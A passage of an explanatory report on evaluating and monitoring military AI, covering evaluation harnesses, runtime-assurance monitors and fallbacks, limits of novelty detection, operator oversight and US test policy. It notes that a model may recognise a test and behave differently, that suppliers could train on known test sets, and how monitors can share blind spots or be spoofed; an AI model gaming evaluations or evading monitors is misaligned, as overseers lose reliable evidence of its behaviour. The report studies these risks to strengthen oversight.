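Few ready-made tests exist for such workflows. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* counts 8,208 benchmarking studies tied to language models in 2025, up from 54 in 2022, and estimates that about 2 per cent relate to defence. Most of those concern cyberattacks and biosecurity. The count comes from a simple search of one public repository, so it would miss classified work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* finds that the department lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses.

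In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office in Silicon Valley, asked companies to help fill the gap by providing an "evaluation harness", software that connects to any supplier's model, runs tests and scores the results. The request, part of a joint project with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence called MYSTIC DEPOT, also covers benchmarks for the government's own tasks. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) reports that the harness must work on unclassified, classified and isolated networks and monitor models continuously.

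The benchmarks are meant to start from a mission, identify the capabilities that matter for it and break them into measurable tasks. This applies the approach of the summarising example to many workflows. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* adds that the benchmarks should resist gaming, use open models to set fair baselines and adapt as requirements change. Resistance to gaming matters because a supplier who knew the 299 report sets could train a model on them. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it than in ordinary use.

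The harness must also simulate poor or broken communications. In the summarising example, testers could let only 6 of 15 reports through and check whether the summary includes a warning about the missing nine, since a fluent summary of six reports looks the same to the officer as one of fifteen. Automated red-teaming, in which software generates hostile prompts and attack patterns, would cover the planted sentence, at least in the forms the software can produce.

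The last element compares people alone, AI alone and the two together. Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, quotes the unit as wanting to find out whether teams achieve "better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". Suppose the model makes a critical error in 2 per cent of summaries. An analyst who catches half of these errors lowers the rate to 1 per cent, while one who approves everything leaves it at 2 per cent. A test of the model alone would not show this difference.

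Companies had until 24 March to respond. Neither the unit nor the press appears to have reported an award by October 2026, so it is unclear whether anyone is building the system.

### Whether acceptance task by task is enough

Supporters of task-by-task acceptance argue that "AI" is too broad a category to approve or reject. Wood and colleagues want debates to focus on particular systems and the uses people design them for. CSIS would have defence organisations test how well language models interpret a commander's intent and handle ambiguity, as they would test junior staff officers, and measure how much the models improve the work. Armed forces also manage new officers without listing every mistake they could make, by giving them limited duties, checking the results and extending the duties gradually.

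Comparing a language model to a junior officer works less well for errors. A junior officer who writes clear, well-sourced summaries probably also knows when a source is missing, but a language model that writes such summaries may not. A new version of a model can also lose an ability that the old one had. Unlike an individual officer's mistakes, a model's mistake can occur in every headquarters on the same day if they all use copies of that model.

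Others think that no list of tests is good enough yet for some uses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended his company's refusal to allow fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance partly by arguing that some uses exceed what today's technology can "safely and reliably do" (quoted in Blaze Media's *Why Big Tech's biggest just signed on*). His statement, made during a contract dispute, included no failure rates. Shrivastava and colleagues draw a more limited conclusion from their experiments and urge further consideration before anyone uses language models to inform military decisions. Kane and Chaudhry favour wide adoption but warn that operators learn to distrust a model whose failure modes nobody has mapped.

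Much depends on whether someone can catch an error that the requirement did not list. A duty officer can check a cited summary against the original report. Checking a target suggestion may mean confirming who is inside a building, and the pace of the Iran campaign left little time for that. At a thousand strikes in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, ten teams sharing the work equally would have had about 14 minutes per target. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

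Legal review is even harder to test. The Brennan Center notes reports that the Pentagon used AI in Iran to evaluate whether strikes were lawful. A tester could count wrong grid references in such an assessment, but qualified lawyers may disagree about whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The programme would then have no agreed answer to score against, and a well-written justification for an unlawful strike could look much like a sound one.

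## Monitoring and fallback in the field

A programme that cannot list every condition a system might meet can instead require the system to detect when it has left its tested conditions and respond safely. In volcanic ash, the example drone would have to warn the operator that its detector's boxes were no longer dependable, but the detector would not have to find tanks. Engineers call this runtime assurance because the checking happens while the system runs.

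### A learned component with a backup

*GURU* (2026), which applies runtime assurance to teams of AI agents, traces it to the Simplex architecture, described by Sha in 2001, and from there to aircraft flight control and spacecraft. The arrangement has four steps:

1. The learned component, which usually performs best, proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks whether the system is still in conditions where that component is dependable.
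3. A switching rule uses the monitor's result to decide which component is in control.
4. If the result is bad, a simpler and more dependable backup takes over.

A monitor can also block one unacceptable action and leave the learned component in control, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes.

Suppose the illustrative drone gains a learned flight controller that handles gusts well, and that the drone must never cross a certain border. The monitor reads the distance to the border from GPS, and the backup is a hand-written autopilot that brakes and hovers. If the drone flies at up to 20 metres per second (*v*), switching takes half a second (*t*) and the backup slows the drone by 4 metres per second every second (*a*), stopping takes:

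*v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*) = 10 + 50 = 60 metres

The rule must therefore switch at least 60 metres from the border, plus a margin for wind and GPS error. An engineer can derive that distance from physics and test the rule as thoroughly as the battery rule, without knowing how the learned controller works. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft paper, explains that this is attractive because developers can retrain or replace the learned component without repeating the safety argument, provided that argument rests on the monitor. It also warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions under which this holds.

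The vehicle detector is harder to protect, because no equation gives the point at which it starts to mislabel trucks.

| Part | For the flight controller | For the vehicle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Distance to the border, which engineers can verify conventionally | A score computed from the image, which needs statistical testing |
| Switching rule | A written rule, which they can verify conventionally | A written rule, but with a threshold taken from data |
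| Backup | A hand-written autopilot, which they can verify conventionally | Plain video and an operator, whose performance they have to measure |

The Department of Defense warns that runtime assurance creates new ways to fail. Testers must verify that the monitor works in real time, that the backup performs the mission adequately, and that the system switches promptly in both directions. If the drone's score hovered around the threshold, for example, the boxes would flicker, much like the labels that drove analysts away from Maven. Engineers could prevent this with a rule that hides the boxes after ten frames above the threshold and restores them only after 30 seconds below it.

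### Turning unfamiliarity into a number

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into three types, using the example of a system that finds the runway during landing. The first type checks whether operating conditions are inside the operational design domain (ODD). On the drone, ordinary software could do part of this by calculating the sun's height from the time and position. The second looks for data unlike the training data, and the third tries to predict when the model's answer will be wrong. The paper describes novelty as at best a rough proxy for error, since a model may get an unfamiliar image right and a familiar one wrong.

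A novelty detector reduces each image to a single score. One common method uses features, the numbers a model computes internally before it gives its answer. Developers store the features of the training images. In service, the software computes the features of each new frame and measures their distance from those of, for example, the fifth-closest stored image. That distance is the score, and a large one suggests that the frame is unfamiliar.

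To set a threshold, developers might score 1,000 familiar images kept out of training and choose the value that 50 of them exceed, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent. They have no such sample of unforeseen conditions, so a catch rate of 95 per cent describes only the unfamiliar images chosen for a test.

Even a detector that achieved 95 per cent in service would mostly raise false alarms when novelty is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 frames are novel:

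| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel frames | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar frames | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All frames | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16 per cent, are real. If the drone moved to a region where half the frames were novel, the same detector would raise 4,750 real alarms and 250 false ones, so 95 per cent would be real. Its alarms are therefore better evidence of a wholesale change, such as the first snow, than of a single unfamiliar decoy.

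Requiring ten alarms in a row would remove isolated false alarms but not those caused by a shadow that stays in view, and it could miss a decoy that appears for only a few frames.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports the most favourable recent result. In 100 difficult scenarios, a vision system failed 31 times without any internal warning, and a separate monitor caught 29 of them. The monitor applied written rules to tracked objects, so it could raise an alarm when a nearby pedestrian disappeared from the system's output without leaving the scene. It raised no false alarms in normal operation. With only 31 failures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate is about 79 to 99 per cent, assuming the failures were independent.

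Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, 2026) built a monitor to predict when YOLOv8, an object detector, would miss a person. It compares YOLOv8's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and raises an alarm when the two diverge. They set the threshold for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. On ordinary photographs without the monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3 per cent of people, compared with 84.5 per cent in the images the monitor accepted. The second figure excludes people in the rejected images, whom a backup would have to find.

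The table gives the share of people found in accepted images, with the same threshold throughout. The standard monitor measures the distance to stored training images.

| Images | New monitor | Standard monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 84.5% | 65.1% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Sketches | 29.5% | 32.7% |
| Average of six unfamiliar kinds | 34.2% | 32.8% |

The new monitor's advantage shrinks from 19 percentage points to 3 in bad weather and to about 1 on average. Several of the unfamiliar kinds of image, such as cartoons and tattoos, matter little for a drone, but its operator would especially want help in bad weather.

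A buyer also cannot rely on a detector's past record. In *SABRE* (2026), methods that worked well on natural images fell below chance on images of medical tissue, where they scored familiar tissue as more unusual than outliers. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared detectors across 13 deployment settings, and the best one changed in seven of them. Neither comparison used military images, but the buyer of a drone fleet that moves between deserts, forests and cities must also choose a detector before seeing the data.

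One explanation, from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), is that many methods reuse a model trained to tell known classes apart, and that model's uncertainty about the class doesn't measure novelty. The drone's detector might give a low confidence score to a half-hidden truck of a familiar type and a high one to a new kind of farm machine that it mislabels as an armoured vehicle. A monitor based on those scores would flag the truck and miss the farm machine.

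### When novelty detection cannot be learned

Better engineering can't remove every limit on detecting novel data. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, a method can't learn from familiar examples alone to detect every kind of novel data. Learning here means that as the training data grow, the method's expected error approaches the lowest error that any detector of the chosen type could achieve.

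One obstacle is overlap. Suppose a certain blurred image could equally well show a familiar truck or a new enemy vehicle. If new vehicles are rare, the best detector leaves such images alone, and if they are common, it flags them. The training data contain no new vehicles, so they cannot reveal how common these will be. Fang and colleagues express what learnability requires as a condition on the lowest achievable errors:

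*E*(mixture) = (1 − *α*) · *E*(familiar) + *α* · *E*(novel)

Here *α* (alpha) is the share of novel data, and the condition must hold for every *α* from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The right-hand side is zero because a detector that never raises an alarm makes no mistakes on familiar images, and one that always raises an alarm makes none on novel images. But where the two kinds of image overlap, no single detector can classify both without error, so the left-hand side is above zero for a mixture and the condition fails.

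Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and novel inputs do not overlap, because familiar examples do not show where novel ones begin. For one common type of neural network, Fang and colleagues showed that detection is learnable in that setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that a guarantee that depends on ever-growing training data is of little practical use to a buyer. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a longer version of the paper, reaches similar conclusions for a second measure of performance.

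Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and novel data is not enough to make detection learnable, even if a method may use as many examples as each case needs. But they prove that such a method can succeed when a guaranteed minimum distance separates the two. They suggest that real data may often have helpful properties like this, which would explain why detectors can work well in practice. Fang and colleagues likewise find that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ in content and style, though they do not expect any detector to work universally.

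In war, an enemy has a reason to close that gap. An army can disguise its new missile launcher as an ordinary truck.

### The monitor needs its own requirement

A buyer might require the drone to warn of at least 95 per cent of unfamiliar scenes, with at most one false warning per flight hour. At 30 frames per second, an hour contains 108,000 frames, so a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per frame would produce about 5,400 false alarms before any grouping. The buyer would also have to specify which unfamiliar scenes the test includes, so the list *D* from the detector's requirement is needed again as a list of conditions for testing the monitor. In *Taming Silent Failures*, the two missed failures showed a gap of this kind, because the monitor's initial specification had focused on the confidence and consistency of detections.

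A monitor is most useful if it fails at different times from the component it monitors. Suppose the detector makes a serious error in 1 per cent of passes and the monitor misses 5 per cent of those errors. Then five passes in 10,000 result in a serious error without a warning. If glare impairs both and the monitor misses 60 per cent of the errors, the number rises to 60 in 10,000.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of such shared blind spots. In tests of 40 novelty detectors on seven benchmarks, most were worse at spotting a subtle unfamiliar object when its colour differed from that of the region the model had learned to examine. With a model that classifies reddish skin lesions, one widely used detector scored 31.5 per cent higher on a standard measure of detection when the unfamiliar ink was red than when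 it was black. A drone monitor built on features tuned to green hulls might similarly miss a strange white vehicle.

Engineers can reduce shared failures by using different designs. *GURU* cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern about simultaneous failure is a software fault present in every identical copy, and design diversity is the established defence. On the drone, a separate visibility sensor would be more independent than a second model that examines the same hazy picture, but it could not detect a new decoy.

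An enemy can also attack the monitor. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of radio networks, existing guarantees assume that the monitor's errors are either zero or random. A wider margin at the border covers most random GPS errors of a few metres. But if an enemy broadcasts a false signal that moves the drone's apparent position by 2 kilometres, the monitor may never switch to the fallback, even though its code is correct.

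### Fallback when stopping is costly

A car with a failing camera can often slow down and pull over. Sofia and colleagues point out that stopping outside validated conditions suits many civilian systems, but in defence it is often better to keep operating in a degraded state, because inaction can itself be a mission failure. They propose that systems adjust during operation how much risk they accept.

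The adjustment can follow a simple rule. If *p* is the chance that continuing leads to a harmful error, falling back is worthwhile when:

*p* > cost of falling back / cost of the error

Suppose the error does 20 units of harm. On a training flight, sending the drone home does 1 unit, so it is justified when the chance of error is above 5 per cent. If soldiers under fire depend on the drone's video, losing the video might do 5 units, which raises the threshold to 25 per cent. If an alarm puts the chance of error at 16 per cent, the drone should go home in the first case but not in the second. Commanders under pressure could use the same reasoning to excuse almost any risk, so a programme should set the permitted range before the mission.

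Each fallback for the drone also has its own cost:

- Going home leaves the area unwatched and may lead an enemy to the operators.
- Landing at once could give an enemy a copy of the detector to experiment on.
- Hiding the boxes keeps the drone in place, but an operator could mistake an empty screen for an empty field. The display therefore has to distinguish "no vehicles found" from "detector off".
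- Handing control to the operator works only if the radio link does.

An enemy may jam that link when the system needs help. Sofia and colleagues therefore want autonomous systems to be able to abort a mission on their own when communications fail. For autonomous weapons, Department of Defense policy requires reviewers to verify that the system completes an engagement within the commander's intended time, obtains further orders, or terminates the engagement. If the link is jammed and the time has expired, the system can only terminate the engagement. But an enemy who knows this can end the engagement by jamming the link, and one who knows what triggers the drone's novelty alarm could paint strange patterns on roofs to send it home.

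Switching control can also be dangerous. The Department of Defense describes a case in which experts analysed the safety of an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before flight tests. They found that the protection against leaving the safe flight limits was inadequate, that some handovers between the human and the software were ambiguous, and that the manoeuvre for returning control to the human might be unsafe. They also found 50 further safety-critical issues, and the analysis led to 49 changes in the test procedures.

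### The operator as a monitor

Many military systems rely on a person to spot errors and take over as a backup. The Department of Defense tells testers to check a human backup's attention, fatigue, response time and bias.

An operator may be unable to check every alarm. At 30 frames per second, the 590 alarms in the earlier example would arrive in about five and a half minutes, but checking them at 10 seconds each would take 98 minutes. Grouping alarms would reduce the work, but if the groups had the same mix of true and false alarms as the frames, five in six would still be false. Zimmermann and colleagues call the resulting problem alarm fatigue and try to reduce it by ignoring novelty that does not affect how well the system detects people.

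A system that almost never raises an alarm creates the opposite problem, because an operator who waits for hours may get bored and stop looking closely. Operators can also miss things when they concentrate on another task. In the invisible gorilla experiment, participants counting basketball passes often failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. A drone operator counting trucks may similarly overlook what the detector has missed.

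Over-trust is harder to see, because approving a correct answer after checking it looks the same as approving it without checking. The officer who described accepting Maven's conclusions in quick succession may have been right to accept every one. Testers can tell the difference by inserting known errors into a realistic exercise. If they plant 100 errors over several long shifts and operators stop 40, the programme can count on operators to stop at most 40 per cent of errors in the field, since people may be more alert during a test. The programme should also measure how many correct answers operators reject, because an operator who rejects everything would stop all 100 errors.

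### After the system enters service

Because complete testing before deployment is often impossible, the Department of Defense recommends continuing to evaluate systems after acceptance through data logging, user feedback, regular tests in realistic scenarios and red teams. This work requires people and computing for as long as the system is in service, and tests can disrupt operations.

Logs that contain only alarms are misleading because they omit the novel frames that the monitor missed. In the earlier example, the 9,410 frames without an alarm include five novel ones. An engineer who reviewed 1,000 of those frames at random would have only a 43 per cent chance of finding any. For a 95 per cent chance, the engineer would need to review about 4,200, or nearly half. Operators' complaints can direct the search, but they won't include a tank that both the detector and the operator missed.

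When developers find a fault in the logs, they can retrain the detector. Department policy on autonomous weapons requires a demonstration before fielding that developers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Sofia and colleagues want certification to keep up with such changes by re-examining only the parts of the assurance case that a change affects. This works well for the drone's battery rule, which has a clear boundary, but every retrained detector must be fully retested. If the new version fixes 20 of the old one's errors on a fixed set of trucks and introduces 15 new ones, the average improves, but the programme still needs to know which trucks the detector now gets wrong.

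If the monitor uses the detector's features, retraining the detector also changes the monitor's scores, and a threshold that once gave a 5 per cent false-alarm rate may now give 1 per cent or 20. Engineers therefore have to set the threshold again and repeat the tests on unfamiliar images.

Commanders can also change where they use the system. The Department of Defense describes task-based certification, in which an autonomous system starts with approval for limited operations and gains tasks as it matures, as a human operator does in training. A few confirmed errors in snow should be enough to suspend the drone's detector in those conditions while engineers investigate. Lifting the suspension should require tests in snow, not just more successful flights in summer.

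## How defence organisations set, check and waive requirements

Someone needs the authority to suspend the example drone's detector in snow and to require new tests before it returns to use. Officials also need authority over each figure in its requirement. One sets the figure, another checks it, and a third may decide that the mission cannot wait for the result of the check. In the United States, many offices share these powers, and since 2025 the Pentagon has abolished or shrunk some of the offices that used to slow programmes down.

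### From a military need to a contract

Until 2025, most significant American weapons began in the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). A military service described something its forces could not do and proposed measurable attributes for a system that would fill the gap. The most important attributes, called key performance parameters, each had a minimum acceptable value. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a committee of senior officers, then reviewed the need and the figures. The Department of Defense's February 2025 test guidebook still assumes this process.

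In August 2025 the department ordered an end to JCIDS. The council stopped validating the services' own requirements and began ranking the most pressing problems across the armed forces, and a new board matches money to those problems. Each service now approves most of its own requirements. Critics had long complained that JCIDS was so slow that the threat could change before anyone signed a contract. The reform saves time, but fewer people outside the service now question a figure before a supplier has to meet it.

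A programme office turns the approved requirement into a specification and then a contract. For a learned component, the contract must also state whether the buyer may inspect the training data, keep the system's logs and give a copy of the model to a red team. Under US procurement rules, the government's default rights to technical data depend largely on who paid for development. A company that trained a model with its own money can therefore keep much of it private unless the buyer negotiates access.

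Buyers have had little help with that negotiation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in April 2026 that Defense Department policy did not require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as which contract terms on data rights and testing had worked. If the drone's programme office found wording that secured access to the training images, the next office might have to work it out again.

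### Two kinds of tester, and the official who accepts the risk

Developmental testers work with the supplier while the system is still changing. They measure it against the specification and look for faults that engineers can fix. Operational testers give the system to ordinary troops in realistic conditions and judge whether it is effective and suitable for combat. For the drone, developmental testers would measure detection at 3 kilometres' visibility. Operational testers might lend it to an infantry battalion for two weeks, with an opposing force free to hide its vehicles.

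Operational testers can fail a system that meets every written requirement. The Navy bought the P-8A patrol aircraft mainly to hunt submarines, but its key performance parameters included reliability and the number of torpedoes and sonar buoys it carried. J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing from 2009 to 2017, pointed out that a contractor could have met them all with an aircraft that could not find a submarine.

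In December 2024 Gilmore's former office issued DoDM 5000.101, a manual for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire tests examine what weapons do to their targets and how well a system survives a hit. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who considered some of the office's functions redundant, ordered it cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. The services' own test organisations still run the trials, but the office reviews their plans and reports to Congress independently of the service that wants the weapon. The smaller office can scrutinise fewer programmes, at a time when the services have gained more control over their own requirements.

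Acquisition officials, not testers, decide whether to accept the risk that remains. Under the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, engineers grade each hazard by severity and likelihood, and the grade determines which official may accept the risk. Suppose the drone programme treats an artillery strike on a mislabelled truck as a hazard that could kill. If engineers rate its likelihood as "occasional", only the service's top acquisition official can accept the risk. If they rate it "remote", a programme executive officer one level down can accept it, and if "improbable", the programme manager can. If a test underestimates the error rate, engineers may therefore rate the hazard as too unlikely and leave the decision to a lower-ranking official.

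### What Directive 3000.09 requires of weapons

Weapons that use autonomy have additional rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the example drone, even if an artillery unit fires at vehicles the detector has found. If engineers added a missile, the rules would depend on whether a person or the drone chose the target.

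| Version of the drone | Category | Testing under the directive | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed, with an operator reading the boxes | Not covered | None | None |
| Armed, with an operator choosing each vehicle | Semi-autonomous | Required | Not required |
| Armed, choosing and attacking vehicles itself | Autonomous | Required | Required before development and again before fielding |

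Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior approval. They include systems that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they engage objects rather than people. Many counter-drone weapons could fit that description.

Testing of both armed versions must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works as anticipated in realistic environments "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. A separate clause requires the services to use AI that is resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing (deceiving a system with false signals).

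The word "adaptive" sets a demanding standard if taken seriously. The KataGo experiments showed that a program could beat every known opponent and still lose to a newly trained one. To meet the standard, the drone's testers would have to let a red team study the detector's mistakes, repaint its own vehicles and try again.

But for the AI itself, the directive calls for testers to verify and validate that it is "robust according to design requirements". The directive's definition of a failure includes decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", which design requirements can cover only in part. The directive also calls for an analysis of unanticipated behaviour, which gives testers grounds to look beyond the specification. However, a supplier could cite the clause on design requirements to argue that the specification is the standard.

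The directive does not set an error rate either. In it, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, rather than achieving the lowest possible risk. Under the directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, as well as "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. For the AI parts, the under secretary works with the chief digital and AI officer on testable requirements that implement the department's ethical principles and its Responsible AI plan.

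Three senior officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development. They check, among other things, that the programme plans to test it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. Before fielding, a slightly different group of three checks that its performance has been tested and that monitoring is in place to detect changes in the environment, the data or the way the weapon is used. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. If the reviewers approved an armed drone for "land warfare", its developers might be able to retrain it for snow without another review, whereas an approval for named deserts would make a new review more likely.

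In urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the section on testing, so the weapon must still be tested. However, officials also use the senior review to confirm that the tests were adequate and the monitoring exists. If the deputy secretary waives the review, those checks depend on the service that wants to field the weapon.

### A revision without a public text

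In May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that it "absolutely needs updating", citing enemy capabilities and lessons from Iran. According to The Cipher Brief, he also expected policy to change more often and to distinguish levels of risk. A system that hunts for mines in a strait, for example, threatens fewer bystanders than one that attacks vehicles in a town.

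Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026, so the deadline was 3 September. Officials were still revising the directive later that month, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, Adevărul's Romanian account of Washington Post reporting. No revised text appears to have been public by then, so outsiders could not tell what would happen to the robustness clauses.

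At UN talks in Geneva in September, the United States and Russia had several provisions removed from draft international rules on lethal autonomous weapons. One would have required such systems to operate predictably and safely, and another would have required a person to verify targets identified by AI. The American position is weak evidence about the directive, because a government can oppose a clause in a treaty and keep a similar one in its own policy.

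Just Security argues for clearer definitions rather than a complete rewrite. Some weapons can already select and attack targets on their own, but armed forces operate them as semi-autonomous weapons by policy alone. The classification matters for robustness because it determines who reviews the weapon. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it is not intended to work autonomously in any mode. So if the armed drone's software has a setting that lets it attack without the operator's approval, the drone needs senior review, even if operators normally choose every target. But the exemption depends on intent, so a service could try to avoid the review by arguing that nobody intends to use the setting.

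### Speed and the power to waive

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive the department's own (non-statutory) requirements for testing, contracting and hiring, as Kane and Chaudhry describe. The board cannot waive the law that requires major weapons programmes to complete operational testing before full-scale production. But small drones and software updates are often too small to count as major programmes, so much of their testing is required only by department policy, which the board can waive.

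The strategy also introduced the 30-day deadline for adopting new commercial models. Hegseth explained his reasoning in a speech at SpaceX that January, calling military AI a race in which the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the impacts of imperfect alignment". In September he said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

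Hegseth applied the same reasoning to defences against drones. In a memorandum issued in September and corrected in November, he told officials that when a request to use counter-drone equipment is delayed or denied, they must record this as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, links the policy to a surge in unauthorised drone flights over American bases.

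Delay can also do harm that a test plan rarely shows. Suppose enemy drones attack a base once a month, and an untested defence would stop half of the attacks. Waiting six months for test results would allow three successful attacks that the defence could have prevented. Developers can also learn things from early use that they cannot learn on a test range. American developers improved Maven's algorithms in Ukraine because users had found that the algorithms failed on snow and tanks.

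The Patriot shootings in Iraq show the opposing risk, that an air defence weapon that misclassifies aircraft can kill friendly pilots. Counter-drone weapons carry the same risk. A record of "risk of inaction" counts the attacks that a delay allowed, but a commander also needs an estimate of the wrongful engagements that more testing would have prevented. Reusing another unit's test results could save time and still provide that estimate, if the results came from similar conditions. Results from a desert range with no civilian air traffic would be little use for predicting how a weapon would perform at a base beside an airport.

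Kane and Chaudhry accept much of the argument for speed and consider the removal of many internal barriers long overdue, but they object that the department did not build the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. In May 2026 it increased the number of AI companies authorised on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without matching growth in staff or testing infrastructure. The June presidential memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars but assigned no office or money to it. The department also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, which made the strategy's results hard to judge.

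Owen Daniels of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, considers care and speed compatible. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), he argues that responsible AI should mean the same as operationally effective AI, because testing helps operators understand what a system can do.

The argument for early fielding is strongest when mistakes are easy to see, do little harm and can be reversed. If the unarmed drone mistakenly draws a box around a barn, the operator can ignore it and report the error. An autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong vehicle may supply equally useful data, but it may also kill the people inside. In both cases, developers can learn from mistakes only if somebody monitors the system and records them.

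### What the GAO found in ten projects

Some projects may have no such monitoring. Between June and August 2025 the GAO asked ten parts of the Defense Department about one AI project each. They included all the main armed services, two intelligence agencies and Special Operations Command, and the projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives these results:

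| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do any requirements match the department's Responsible AI tenets? | Four respondents said none did |
| Will the system's outputs be continuously monitored after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |

The tenets are six priorities from a May 2021 memorandum, on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that they are not binding. She told NPR that the department had signalled that offices should implement them, but in "a memo", not an instruction (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Some projects were also at an early stage, so their offices may not yet have written all the requirements.

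The ten projects cannot represent the department. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, lists 378 reported uses, and officials thought the true total was probably higher. The ten were not a random sample, and the GAO cautions against generalising from them. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 12 and 74 per cent. The offices responsible for the projects also supplied the answers, and the survey ended five months before Hegseth's strategy, so it does not measure the strategy's effects.

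The question about tenets is also an imperfect measure of robustness. An office with an exact requirement for performance in haze could still answer that nothing matched the tenets, while another could quote the tenets in its specification without including anything testers could measure. The three uncertain answers about monitoring are easier to interpret, because a system's owner who does not know whether anyone will watch its outputs probably has no settled plan for finding its failures.

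There is also evidence of understaffing from outside the survey. By February 2026 the Responsible AI Division, which helps the rest of the department apply the tenets, had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan. Its working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told the GAO that collaboration could have eased problems they faced in that period. The department accepted the GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but by 22 October it had done neither.

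In an answer about contracts, an Air Force respondent reported that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny. This is a single response, but the problem it describes can undermine a test even when everyone follows the rules.

### How a weak detector can pass

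The next three cases are illustrations based on the example drone, and each ends in a formal pass.

In the first, the supplier helps to define the test. The test uses 100 armoured vehicles, 60 in full view and 40 partly hidden. The detector finds 57 of the vehicles in full view and 26 of the partly hidden ones, or 83 per cent overall, and fails the 90 per cent requirement. Before the test, the supplier had suggested scoring only vehicles in full view, because people disagree about how much of a partly hidden vehicle is visible. Under that rule the detector scores 95 per cent and passes. The supplier's reason may be sincere, and testers need its engineers to explain the sensor and the software. But the buyer should set the scoring rule, and the commanders should know which vehicles it leaves out.

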